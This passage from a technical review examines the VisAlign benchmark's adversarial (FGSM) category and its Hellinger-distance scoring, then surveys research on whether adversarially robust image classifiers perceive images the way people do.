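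The labels for the other 700 images in each set follow from the researchers' own definitions. Most of these labels are hardly controversial, since nobody would call a truck a tiger. Category 7 is less clear, because most people would call a drawing of a giraffe a giraffe, and a model that did so would count as wrong. People might abstain if told to accept only realistic photographs, but their answer would then depend on the instructions as much as on what they saw.

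### The FGSM category

Lee and colleagues made Category 3 by applying FGSM to Category 1 photographs. They used gradients from pretrained classifiers supplied by PyTorch, a widely used programming library. They stored the altered photographs in the test set, so every model receives the same images regardless of its own gradients.

The premise is that people easily recognise the animal in these pictures, so a well-aligned model should too. Each altered photograph keeps its original label with a probability of 1. Category 3 tests whether a model ignores changes that people ignore, while the Must-Abstain categories test whether it detects differences that people notice. A model could pass the first test by being insensitive to all changes, or the second by abstaining on every image.

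Category 1 also serves as a control for Category 3. The attack alters ordinary photographs, so the animals and their poses are the same in both categories, and a gap in results between them is largely due to the perturbation.

VisAlign's adversarial images are all altered pictures of the ten mammals. An attacker might instead alter a picture of a truck until a model confidently labels it "tiger" rather than abstaining. VisAlign has no category for such images, although Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown that networks readily classify noise as digits.

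### Measuring the distance from the human answer

To score a model, Lee and colleagues compare two lists of eleven probabilities, one from people and one from the model. They use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If people give answer i a probability of $p_i$ and the model gives it $q_i$, the standard form is

$$h(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}$$

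It is 0 when the two lists are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Multiplying out the square gives $p_i + q_i - 2\sqrt{p_i q_i}$. Both lists add up to 1, so the sum over all answers is $2 - 2\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, and the distance becomes

$$h(P,Q) = \sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

For a Must-Act or Must-Abstain image, the human label gives one answer a probability of 1 and all the others 0. Only one term of the sum remains. If q is the probability that the model gives to the human answer, then

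$$h = \sqrt{1-\sqrt{q}}$$

| Probability of the human answer | Distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 |

The distance rises steeply at first. A drop in the model's confidence in the correct label from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.23 to the distance, almost as much as a drop from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the model still labels the image correctly at 0.9.

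The formula for these images doesn't depend on how the model divides the rest of its probability, which contradicts one reason Lee and colleagues give for choosing the Hellinger distance. They compare a human label of [1, 0, 0] with two model outputs, [0.3, 0, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.4, 0.3]. They point out that Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is the same for both outputs, and claim that the Hellinger distance is different. In its standard form, however, the Hellinger distance is also the same for both, at √(1 − √0.3), or about 0.67.

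The formula printed in their paper is different, and it does separate the two outputs:

$$h(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sum_i\big\|\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big\|_2$$

The norm of a single number is its absolute value, so the printed version adds the absolute differences instead of taking the square root of a sum of squares. It gives 0.91 for [0.3, 0, 0.7] and 1.15 for [0.3, 0.4, 0.3]. A distance of 1.15 contradicts the paper's other claim that the measure stays between 0 and 1. With eleven answers, the printed version can reach about 3.3.

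The published results fit the standard form, which gives a distance of 1.000 when a model never assigns any probability to abstention. One model has that average distance on every Must-Abstain category, where the printed version would give at least 1.41. The scores are therefore probably sound, but for seven of the eight categories they depend only on the probability of the human answer. The distance takes the whole distribution into account only for the Uncertain images, on which people disagree.

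### How much FGSM changed the scores

Lee and colleagues tested two transformers (ViT and Swin), two convolutional networks (DenseNet and ConvNeXt), and MLP-Mixer, which is neither. Each had roughly 300 million parameters. In the main experiment, they trained the networks from scratch on only 12,500 ordinary photographs, a tenth of which they used for validation.

A network with ten outputs has no probability for abstention, so the researchers added one in several ways. The simplest uses the entropy of the ten class probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. The researchers treat the entropy as the probability of abstaining and scale down the ten class probabilities so that all eleven add up to 1. With this method, the average distances over five training runs were:

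| Network | Ordinary photographs (Category 1) | Unusual backgrounds (Category 2) | FGSM (Category 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.106 | 0.362 | 0.221 |
| DenseNet | 0.094 | 0.258 | 0.183 |
| ViT | 0.261 | 0.556 | 0.367 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.211 | 0.461 | 0.354 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.240 | 0.556 | 0.333 |

FGSM raised the distance for every network, by 0.089 to 0.143. If all images in a category had the same distance, the probability given to the right animal would have fallen from 0.98 to 0.90 for Swin and from 0.87 to 0.75 for ViT.

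An average distance doesn't measure how many images fooled the network. Suppose a network gives the correct animal a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. If the entropy is divided by its maximum, ln 10, the abstention probability is 0.03 and the distance is 0.15. If an attack lowers the correct animal's probability to 0.90, the abstention probability rises to 0.24 and the distance to 0.41. This increase in distance is more than twice the rise in Swin's average, yet the network still gives the right label. The entropy method counts a loss of confidence twice, as a lower probability for the animal and a higher probability of abstaining.

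Swin could have gotten anywhere from 0 to about 40 of the 100 FGSM images wrong. An image can only lose its correct label if the probability of the right animal is 0.5 or less, which means a distance of at least 0.54 from the human label. Because the average distance is 0.221, at most about 40 images can be that far away. A fooling rate for Category 3 would have given the exact number.

Unusual backgrounds raised the distance more than FGSM did in all five networks, and about three times as much in ViT and MLP-Mixer. A zebra inside an office was apparently harder for these networks than a zebra with adversarial noise. But this comparison is less controlled than the one between Categories 1 and 3, because Stable Diffusion generated the Category 2 pictures. They therefore show different animals, and may differ from photographs in ways unrelated to the background. The size of the gap also depends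 on ε, since a larger perturbation would have made Category 3 harder.

With ImageNet pretraining, the effect of FGSM on ViT nearly disappeared, and ViT's distance rose only from 0.064 to 0.085. Some of the test photographs also come from ImageNet, so ViT may have seen the originals during pretraining. The other pretrained networks are hard to judge because their results varied so much between runs. DenseNet's average distance on ordinary photographs was 0.535, with a standard deviation of 0.375, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

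### Why the category can't be read alone

The lowest distance on Category 3 in these experiments was 0.044, which is nearly perfect agreement with people on that category. It came from the pretrained ViT with adjusted softmax, an abstention method that also uses entropy but first rescales the network's scores and adds a small gradient-based perturbation to the input, much as an attack would. The same model had a distance of 0.999 on all four Must-Abstain categories, which by the formula above means it gave abstention a probability of only a few millionths. It kept the right label on FGSM photographs of tigers, but it would also have labeled a truck as an animal.

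Lee and colleagues also compute a reliability score, in which a model earns 1 point for naming an animal correctly or abstaining when it should, and loses c points for a wrong answer. It scores zero for abstaining on an image that people can classify, or for naming the original animal in a picture too degraded for most people to recognise. They report totals for c = 0 and c = 450, which differ by 450 times the number of wrong answers. For the pretrained ViT with adjusted softmax, the totals are 390 and −226,410, so it gave 226,800/450 = 504 wrong answers on 900 images.

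The table compares this model with two other versions of the same pretrained ViT. One uses plain entropy, and the other abstains when an image's internal features are far from those of the nearest training images.

| Abstention method | Distance, ordinary | Distance, FGSM | Distance, Must-Abstain categories | Wrong answers out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted softmax | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.999 on all four | 504 |
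| Entropy | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.211 to 0.760 | 174 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.399 | 0.465 | 0.300 to 0.556 | 66 |

Adjusted softmax ranks first on FGSM images and nearest neighbours last, but for wrong answers the order is reversed. The differences on Category 3 therefore have little to do with resisting the attack. All three versions use the same kind of network with the same pretraining, and each has a similar distance on FGSM images and ordinary ones, but they differ in how readily they abstain.

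The rise from Category 1 to Category 3 measures the attack's effect better than the Category 3 score does. The rise is 0.011 for adjusted softmax, 0.021 for entropy and 0.066 for nearest neighbours. It still depends partly on the abstention method, which can respond to the perturbation when the network's label doesn't change.

Averaging all eight categories doesn't solve the problem either. A program that always abstains would have a distance of 1 on the three Must-Act categories, 0 on the four Must-Abstain categories, and at most 1 on the Uncertain images, so its average would be at most 0.5. Lee and colleagues combined five networks with eight abstention methods, and the best combination without pretraining averaged 0.522, which is worse than always abstaining. With pretraining, several combinations did much better than 0.5, and the ViT with entropy reached 0.322.

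The researchers present alignment as a stand-in for reliability because models with a shorter average distance tended to have higher reliability scores in the main experiment. The pretrained ViT is an exception. Its average distance was worse with nearest neighbours (0.460) than with entropy (0.322), but it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers with nearest neighbours.

In discussing these results, Lee and colleagues write that methods based on distances between features, such as nearest neighbours, align better on Must-Act images, and that methods based on softmax probabilities align better on Must-Abstain images. A lower score means better alignment, so their tables mostly show the opposite.

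### Is the label still right?

Crowd workers classified only the Uncertain images, so nobody measured how people classify the FGSM photographs. These photographs keep the labels of the originals, on the assumption that the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. Lee and colleagues examined the test images by hand and describe the noise as slight, but they don't give a value for ε, and the value isn't in the dataset card published with the images either.

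The assumption is probably still safe. Elsayed and colleagues altered images of cats by 32 levels to make them look like dogs, and people with unlimited time still usually recognised the cats. Tigers and elephants are easier to tell apart than cats and dogs, and FGSM computed on an ordinary classifier isn't designed to mislead people.

Assuming that everyone would give the inherited label is less safe. Suppose 2% of people abstained on an FGSM photograph, perhaps because the noise made them doubt it. The human label would be 0.98 for "tiger" and 0.02 for abstention. A model that answered "tiger" with complete certainty would be at a distance of 0.10 from people, nearly as much as FGSM added to Swin's average. Even slight disagreement among people matters because the Hellinger distance rises steeply as their label moves away from certainty. The same is true of the ordinary photographs, so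 some of the distance on Category 1 may come from treating people as unanimous.

If Lee and colleagues had included FGSM photographs at several values of ε in their survey, each photograph would have its own distribution of human labels. These distributions would show the ε at which people become uncertain, and comparing them with model outputs would show whether models become uncertain at the same ε.

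### What the attack can test

The missing ε matters more for judging how hard the category is. A distance of 0.221 would mean serious weakness at an ε of 1 level but considerable resistance at 16 levels, and without ε nobody can compare the results with those on RobustBench. Since the test images are public, a researcher could in principle recover ε by subtracting each original photograph from its altered version. But if the altered images were saved as JPEG files, compression would have changed the perturbation.

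The choice of source classifiers also matters because FGSM needs a label to compute the loss, and the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, on which PyTorch's image classifiers are usually trained, include no giraffe, rhinoceros or general class for humans. For images of these, the attack may have pushed the source classifier away from whatever label it predicted, such as another animal. That perturbation could still disturb a network trained on the ten mammals, but less directly than one made to push a classifier away from "giraffe". Lee and colleagues don't explain how they handled these classes.

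For any network other than the PyTorch classifiers it was computed on, Category 3 is a one-step transfer attack, which finds fewer weaknesses than an attack computed on the model itself. Ma and colleagues, who study how to improve transfer attacks, hypothesize that networks learn similar features where those features match human perception, but that each network learns its own where people perceive nothing. If this is right, an attack on PyTorch's classifiers would miss many of the weaknesses specific to the model under test. But Ilyas and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks do share some of the faint patterns, which would explain why the attack worked at all.

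A low distance on Category 3 is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A developer could also train a network on FGSM images computed with the same public classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step adversarial training gave almost no protection against many-step attacks, and a network with that flaw could still get a very low distance. If people still give the images their original labels, a high distance is better evidence of a real weakness, because the attack succeeded without access to the network.

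Even then, the weakness may not be specific to adversarial noise. Lee and colleagues trained their networks on a small set of clean photographs, and random noise of the same size might also have raised the distance. Category 8 includes noisy pictures, but the noise has different strengths and the human labels vary. Testing another 100 copies of the Category 1 photographs, with each pixel moved up or down by ε at random, would show how much of the effect comes from the direction of the perturbation.

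It is also unclear whether 100 images are enough. The researchers justify the number with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the questions in a test separate people who do well from people who do badly. They obtained 0.88, which is within the range they consider ideal. But they calculated it only from answers to the Uncertain images and assumed that it applies to the other categories. For this calculation, the paper gives 127 as the sum of the variances for the 100 images. That figure can't be right as printed, because each answer counts as 0 or 1, so each variance is about 0.25 at most and the sum can't be much more than 25.

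A more informative category would contain images attacked with each model's own gradients, at a stated ε and over many steps. The benchmark could then no longer supply the same files to everyone, and Lee and colleagues would need access to each model's weights to run the attack. They already ask developers to submit models for the closed test set, so they could run it there. The attack would also have to target the abstention method, since an attacker who can't change the label may still make the model abstain on a clear photograph.

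### Other ways to compare models with people

*Natural Adversarial Examples*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that a standard network misclassified, such as animals in unusual surroundings. Because nobody changed these pictures to cause an error, there is no ε to choose, and they aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense. People can usually recognise what they show, and no perturbation casts doubt on the label. But like Category 3, ImageNet-A is a fixed collection made by finding the weaknesses of particular networks, so it may be easier for networks with different weaknesses. Lee and colleagues consider its labels reliable but criticise it for loosely defined classes, some of them unfamiliar to most people, and for covering too few kinds of situation.

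Geirhos and colleagues (2021) compared people and networks more directly in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They showed both the same distorted images and studied whether they made mistakes on the same ones. Their measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance. If people are right on a share a of the images and the model on a share b, two observers with unrelated errors would both be right or both be wrong on a share of

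$$c_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If the observed share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, the error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If people and a model are each right on 80% of the images, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them by chance. If the actual figure is 90%, then κ = (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, so they tend to fail on the same images.

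This measure isn't useful for Category 3. If people recognise every animal, a is 1, and the expected and observed shares both equal the model's accuracy b. Then κ is 0 for every model that makes a mistake, however human-like or strange. Comparing errors requires images on which people also fail, as they do on many of the Uncertain ones. Lee and colleagues object that earlier comparisons of this kind used only distorted images and included none that a viewer should refuse to classify. They also want to know how closely a model reproduces the human answer to each image, which a summary of shared mistakes doesn't show.

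Newer benchmarks compare people with models that take images and answer in words. *Do MLLMs Exhibit Human-like Perceptual Behaviors?* (2026) introduces HVSBench, which covers five fields of human perceptual behaviour. The results for Qwen3-VL, a leading model of this type, left room for improvement. VisAlign could test such models too, but its leaderboard requires eleven probabilities for each image. A developer could estimate these by asking a model the same question a hundred times and counting its answers. Ninety answers of "tiger" and ten refusals would become 0.90 and 0.10, for a distance of 0.23 on a Must-Act image. The wording of the question would affect the score, because a model told that it may decline to answer would probably decline more often.

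## Whether resisting adversarial images means seeing as people do

If a model gives a picture the same label after a small perturbation, as people do, that doesn't show that it sees as people do, because it could differ from them in every other way. For example, VisAlign describes a model that nearly matched people on FGSM photographs but almost never abstained.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore a set of small changes that people presumably ignore too, so the model should be closer to human vision than an ordinary model is. This could be true even if the model is still a long way from seeing as people do.

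### What robustness leaves open

A program that answers "cat" to every picture gives the same answer however an image is perturbed, yet its robust accuracy is only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. High robust accuracy also requires classifying the original photographs correctly. But it covers only those photographs and the images within ε of them.

These neighbourhoods are small. Suppose one photograph gradually fades into another, and at least one pixel value differs by 200 levels between them. If ε is 4 levels, the blend leaves the first photograph's neighbourhood within the first 2% of the fade and enters the second's only in the last 2%. Robustness doesn't constrain how the model classifies the images in between.

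Suppose all images lie on a line, with photographs of cats at 0 and photographs of dogs at 1. People switch from "cat" to "dog" at 0.5, and an attack can move an image by at most ε = 0.05. A model that switches at 0.9 has perfect robust accuracy and agrees with people on every photograph, attacked or not, but it disagrees with them about every image between 0.5 and 0.9. A stronger attack within ε would never reveal this disagreement, because it could not move a photograph into that range.

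Robust models might still place their boundaries roughly where people do. Whether they do is an empirical matter, and the evidence is mixed.

### Gradients that people can interpret

Tsipras and colleagues use a simple model to explain why robust training might bring a network closer to people. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and one feature matches it 95% of the time. Ten thousand other features each have an average value of only 0.03 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses that average, and a classifier that relies on it is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without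 an attack.

In this setting, any classifier with 99% accuracy provably has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A robust model can't use the weak features, so it loses the accuracy they provide. If people can't see those features, not using them removes one difference between the model and people.

The researchers then displayed the input gradients of real networks as pictures to see what the networks respond to. The gradients of normally trained networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. They also ran PGD with a much larger ε than in training. This produced noisy versions of the original photograph on ordinary networks, but on robust networks it often produced something that looked like a different class.

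This evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged themselves, and they describe the gradient experiments as exploratory. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measures how similar input gradients are to separate estimates of the score, which is the direction in which an image would become more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell, as measured by LPIPS, which only approximates human judgement. On small ImageNet pictures, excessively robust models were less accurate, and their gradients were less similar to the score.

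### Perturbations that change what people see

If attacks on robust networks produce features of another class, people should see them too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with 119 people recruited online. They used PGD to perturb photographs against four versions of ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab", without a time limit.

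The main results concern perturbations with an L2 norm of 30, which typically changes each of a picture's 150,528 values by about 20 levels. These perturbations are far larger than those in most robustness tests but still small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130. The researchers estimate that random noise of this size doesn't change people's answers.

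Perturbations computed on the ordinary network had little effect on people. When the researchers computed them on the network trained with a limit of 3 and aimed only to disrupt the original label, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When they aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending the photograph with one from the target category, up to the same distance, had no such effect.

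The targeted figure is more convincing than the 90%. Participants had no option to say they couldn't tell, so some of the 90% may reflect pictures too damaged to recognise, but damage alone wouldn't make people choose the category the researchers had picked. The effect also didn't depend on starting from ImageNet photographs. People chose the target 55% of the time when the starting pictures came from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when the search started from random noise.

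These pictures change people's labels along with the model's, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They are evidence that a robust network and a person are sensitive to some of the same changes, and that an ordinary network mostly responds to other changes. The match was incomplete, since people needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did for the same amount of disruption. Perturbations from the network trained with a limit of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained with a limit of 3, and a limit of 10 gave no further improvement.

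### Images that a network treats as identical

Another way to compare a model with people is to find two pictures that the model represents the same way and ask people whether they look alike. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues started from random noise and changed it step by step until a network's internal features matched those of a target photograph. They then asked people whether the result looked more like the target or the starting noise.

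People chose the target 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 5.3% for the same design with ordinary training. Adversarial training didn't have this effect on every network. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 96% for a robust ResNet-18 but only 39% for a robust VGG16.

This search asks only for matching features. Nanda and colleagues also ran one that looks for trouble. Write g for the network's features, $x_t$ for the target and x for the image under construction. The search minimises

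$$\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x_t)\|_2} - \lambda \cdot \text{LPIPS}(x, x_t)$$

The first term brings the image's features closer to the target's, and the second favors images that look different from the target. The constant λ sets the balance between them. With this search, agreement between networks and people fell close to zero for almost every model, including the robust ones.

No people judged these images in the surveys. The researchers measured how much they differed from the targets with LPIPS, which the search was designed to increase, so a large difference was to be expected as long as the features could still match. But the examples they print for robust networks look nothing like the targets. A robust network can evidently treat very different pictures as the same, even if it seems to share human perception when nobody searches for differences.

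### Robustness and alignment across 144 models

These experiments compare a few networks in detail. Hoak, Li and McDaniel looked for a general relationship across 144 ImageNet models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They measured each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and took its results on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library of tests that compare networks with biological vision.

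The benchmarks fall into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex. Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's. Engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, often on distorted or unusual pictures, so they are not strictly measures of alignment. The table gives R², the share of the variation in robust accuracy explained by a straight-line fit to the models' average scores.

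| Average score | ε = 0.25 levels | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At one level, none of the three relationships is statistically significant. Robust accuracy and average alignment predict each other equally poorly, because R² is the same in both directions.

Some individual benchmarks did better:

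- At the largest ε, the neural benchmark that rose most with robustness compares networks with the responses of V2, an early visual area, to natural textures. Benchmarks based on brain scans tended to have the most negative correlations.
- Robust models more often classified a picture by its shape when shape and texture conflicted, for example in a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.
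- At the smallest ε, robustness also rose with scores on tests of silhouettes and distorted shapes. People recognise objects less well when the shape is broken up, and networks that had the same difficulty tended to be more robust.
- Many other behavioural benchmarks had negative correlations at the two larger values of ε. This group includes Geirhos and colleagues' tests of error consistency.

Hoak and colleagues conclude that training models to do well on the right benchmarks could make them more robust. Their correlations don't establish this, because adversarial training could cause both the robustness and the reliance on shape. Testing 105 benchmarks at three values of ε also gives 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual significance test by chance alone.

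The perturbations were also only a quarter or half a level, too small for an ordinary image file to store. The researchers chose these sizes to show differences between models, because larger perturbations would have reduced many models' accuracy to zero. The results therefore mostly separate models that fail at very small perturbations from those that fail at slightly larger ones, and may not apply to the larger perturbations used on RobustBench.

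The study also casts doubt on some earlier evidence for a link. Seven networks with a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex had seemed unusually robust. These networks altered or masked the gradient, which prevented AutoAttack from running properly. The researchers therefore left them out and suggest that earlier tests overestimated their robustness.

### Searching for images on which models disagree

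The images most likely to reveal a difference between a robust model and people are not close to any photograph, and there are far too many to try at random. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed searching for images on which two models disagree and then asking people what they see. Nobody can agree with both models, so each answer is evidence against at least one of them. The search doesn't need a correct label, whereas the definition of an adversarial example depends on one.

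In that early work on digits and small photographs, people tended to agree more with an adversarially trained model than with an ordinarily trained one, which supports the comparative claim. When both models were robust, the search often produced images that people couldn't recognise. A model that confidently labels such an image differs from human vision, but the label doesn't show where the model's boundary between, say, lions and dogs lies.

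Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among pictures from BigGAN, a network trained to generate realistic images. They used four robust ImageNet models: ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. The search worked as follows:

1. Choose two of the models and assign each a different class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Generate 22 pictures from BigGAN. Each comes from 130 numbers, of which 128 control the picture's details and two control the mixture of the two classes.
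3. Score each picture by how confidently each model gives its assigned answer.
4. Move the search towards the numbers that gave the best scores, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities and A and B their assigned classes, the search minimises

$$-\ln p_1(A \mid x) - \ln p_2(B \mid x)$$

Suppose the first model gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "race car" 0.8. The total is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If the second model gave "race car" only 0.05, the total would be 3.1, so a picture that works on only one model scores badly. The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't interfere with it.

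The researchers used eight classes, which gives 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair of models. For each assignment and each of the six pairs of models, they ranked the pictures by the lower of the two models' confidences and kept the top three, which gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, so every picture received ten judgements. Each time, the participants chose between the two models' labels without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

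| Comparison | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on pictures made to target it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants, on those pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four models, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust models, on all pictures (mean) | 67.3% |
| One participant with another, on all pictures (mean) | 81.3% |

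People usually agreed with one another, so the pictures were not simply too ambiguous to judge. Yet even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the targeted models agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models also did no better than chance when people said they were certain.

The models did slightly better on a measure that also takes confidence into account. On this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15. The two transformers' scores were too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

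### Was chance agreement inevitable?

The two targeted models always give opposite answers, so each person's answer matches exactly one of them. Because every model was a target on the same number of pictures, the four models' average agreement with people has to be about 50%, whatever people answer.

The design doesn't determine how the agreement divides between the models. If one model's boundaries had matched people's, people would have agreed with it on most pictures, and agreement with the other models would have fallen below 50%. Reznik and colleagues checked this with a simulation. They replaced the human answers with random answers drawn from one model's preferences, adding enough variation to match how much real people disagreed. They did this for each of the four models, and the model supplying the answers reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement on the pictures made to target it. Any of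 the four could therefore have scored well if it had matched people.

None did, which is good evidence that none of the four models sees these pictures as people do. But the 50% doesn't estimate how often the models are wrong in general, because two models that each agreed with people on 99% of ordinary photographs could still score about 50% on a set containing only pictures on which the two disagree. Each model does make confident mistakes on pictures that people sort consistently. Such pictures are also easy to find, since eight runs of the search per combination produced 991 of the 1,008 pictures, and additional runs produced the rest.

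Targeting matters for much the same reason that white-box attacks are stronger than transfer attacks. When two models disagree about a picture made to divide them, the disagreement comes from peculiarities of one or both, which other models may not share. This explains why the same four models agreed with people much more often on pictures made with other models. Testing a model only on those pictures would have missed its worst disagreements with people.

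The comparison between targeted models and people is also somewhat unfair, because nobody can run this search on an individual person's visual system, where it might reveal similar peculiarities. The comparison with the 17 other models is fairer because the search targeted neither those models nor any participant. Those models averaged 67.3%, a little over halfway from guessing to the 81.3% at which people agreed with one another. The gap of 14 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2 points.

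Among the 17 models, higher robust accuracy wasn't associated with better agreement. With so few models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a weak relationship.

The experiment tested only robust models, so it can't show whether adversarial training made them more or less like people, and it doesn't contradict the findings of Tsipras and colleagues or Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training can make a network share more of people's sensitivities and still leave its category boundaries in the wrong places. The models' robustness didn't fail, because the pictures lie outside the neighbourhoods that the training covers.

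### Answers that should have changed

Adversarial training can also make a model differ from human vision. It trains the model to give every image within ε of a photograph the same label as the photograph. If ε is large enough to include an image that people would label differently, the training teaches the wrong label for that image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study this error in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. It is the opposite of the usual adversarial error, because the correct label changes but the model's answer doesn't.

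Turning four pixels from black to white may be enough to make a handwritten 4 with an open top look like a 9. That change has an L2 norm of 2, so a model that is robust to every change of that size must still classify the new digit as a 4. An evaluator who counts only changed answers as errors would count this as correct.

Even the common limit of 8/255 may be too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures, as Bartoldson and colleagues' small test with viewers suggested.

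Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, took this error to an extreme by replacing the usual upper limit on the perturbation with a lower one. The attack solves

$$\min_{x'} J(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x'-x\|_2 \ge \varepsilon_l$$

Each step changes the image to lower the loss for the correct label. If the image ends up less than $\varepsilon_l$ from the original, the attack pushes it back out to that distance. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network still gave every picture its correct label with nearly complete confidence, even after the object had turned into coloured noise.

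Five people took part in a pilot study, in which they could also answer "cannot tell". The second column of the table converts the minimum distance into a typical change per pixel value.

| Minimum L2 distance | Typical change | People correct, attack | People correct, random noise | "Cannot tell", attack | Network correct, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11 levels | 88% | 81% | 0% | 100% |
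| 5 | 23 levels | 63% | 50% | 11% | 100% |
| 8 | 37 levels | 37% | 44% | 37% | 100% |
| 12 | 55 levels | 9% | 8% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 74 levels | 8% | 5% | 83% | 100% |

Each figure for the attack rests on only 12 to 23 judgements, but the drop from 88% to 8% is too large to be due to chance. Random noise of the same size impaired people's recognition about as much, so the attack is not especially effective at hiding objects from them. Unusually, the network's confidence stays high. A model that abstains only when its confidence is low would therefore answer on all of these pictures, while people declined to answer on most of the heavily altered ones.

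Some evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that the network still detects the object where people can't. A second network correctly labelled 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures, compared with 14.5% of pictures with equally strong random noise. On ImageNet photographs, however, a second network kept the label for only about one in ten pictures at a moderate distance and for none at the largest. The first network's answer there seems to depend mainly on patterns that other networks don't recognise, much as networks confidently label noise that never contained an object.

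Adversarial training gave no protection against the new attack, which succeeded on every picture for both the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and the undefended one. Under PGD, the trained network had a robust accuracy of 45%, compared with zero for the undefended one. Borji found a correlation of about zero between resistance to the two attacks, though only across a handful of defences.

### Comparing attacks with the parts people use

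Linsley, Feng and colleagues (*Adversarial Alignment*, 2023) proposed judging a model by where an attack has to change the picture as well as by how much. An attack that can fool the model only by distorting a monkey's face should also make the monkey harder for people to recognise, but if altering the leaves behind the monkey is enough, people may ignore even a large change.

The researchers used ClickMe, a collection of maps in which people had marked the parts of objects that help with recognition, such as the faces of animals and the wheels of cars. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs with these maps, they searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed each network's label. They then calculated the rank correlation between the size of the change at each pixel and the pixel's importance on the human map. FGSM wouldn't work for this test because it changes every pixel by the same amount,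 so the sizes can't be correlated with the map.

Across 283 networks, more accurate ones needed larger perturbations to fool them, with a correlation of 0.70. But the attacks on them matched the human maps less well, with a correlation of −0.53, so the changes moved away from the parts people use. The most accurate network labelled 89.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and its attacks had a slightly negative correlation with the maps, at −0.15. A network with 79.0% accuracy had a correlation of 0.38. The attack took only three steps, however, so it may have overestimated how large a change some networks can withstand.

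Adversarially trained networks withstood large perturbations but were less accurate, and attacks on them matched the human maps moderately well. Attacks matched the maps best on networks trained with the neural harmonizer, a training method that penalises a network when the parts of a picture that influence it differ from those on the human map. A ResNet-50 trained this way withstood an average perturbation of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but was 14% more accurate.

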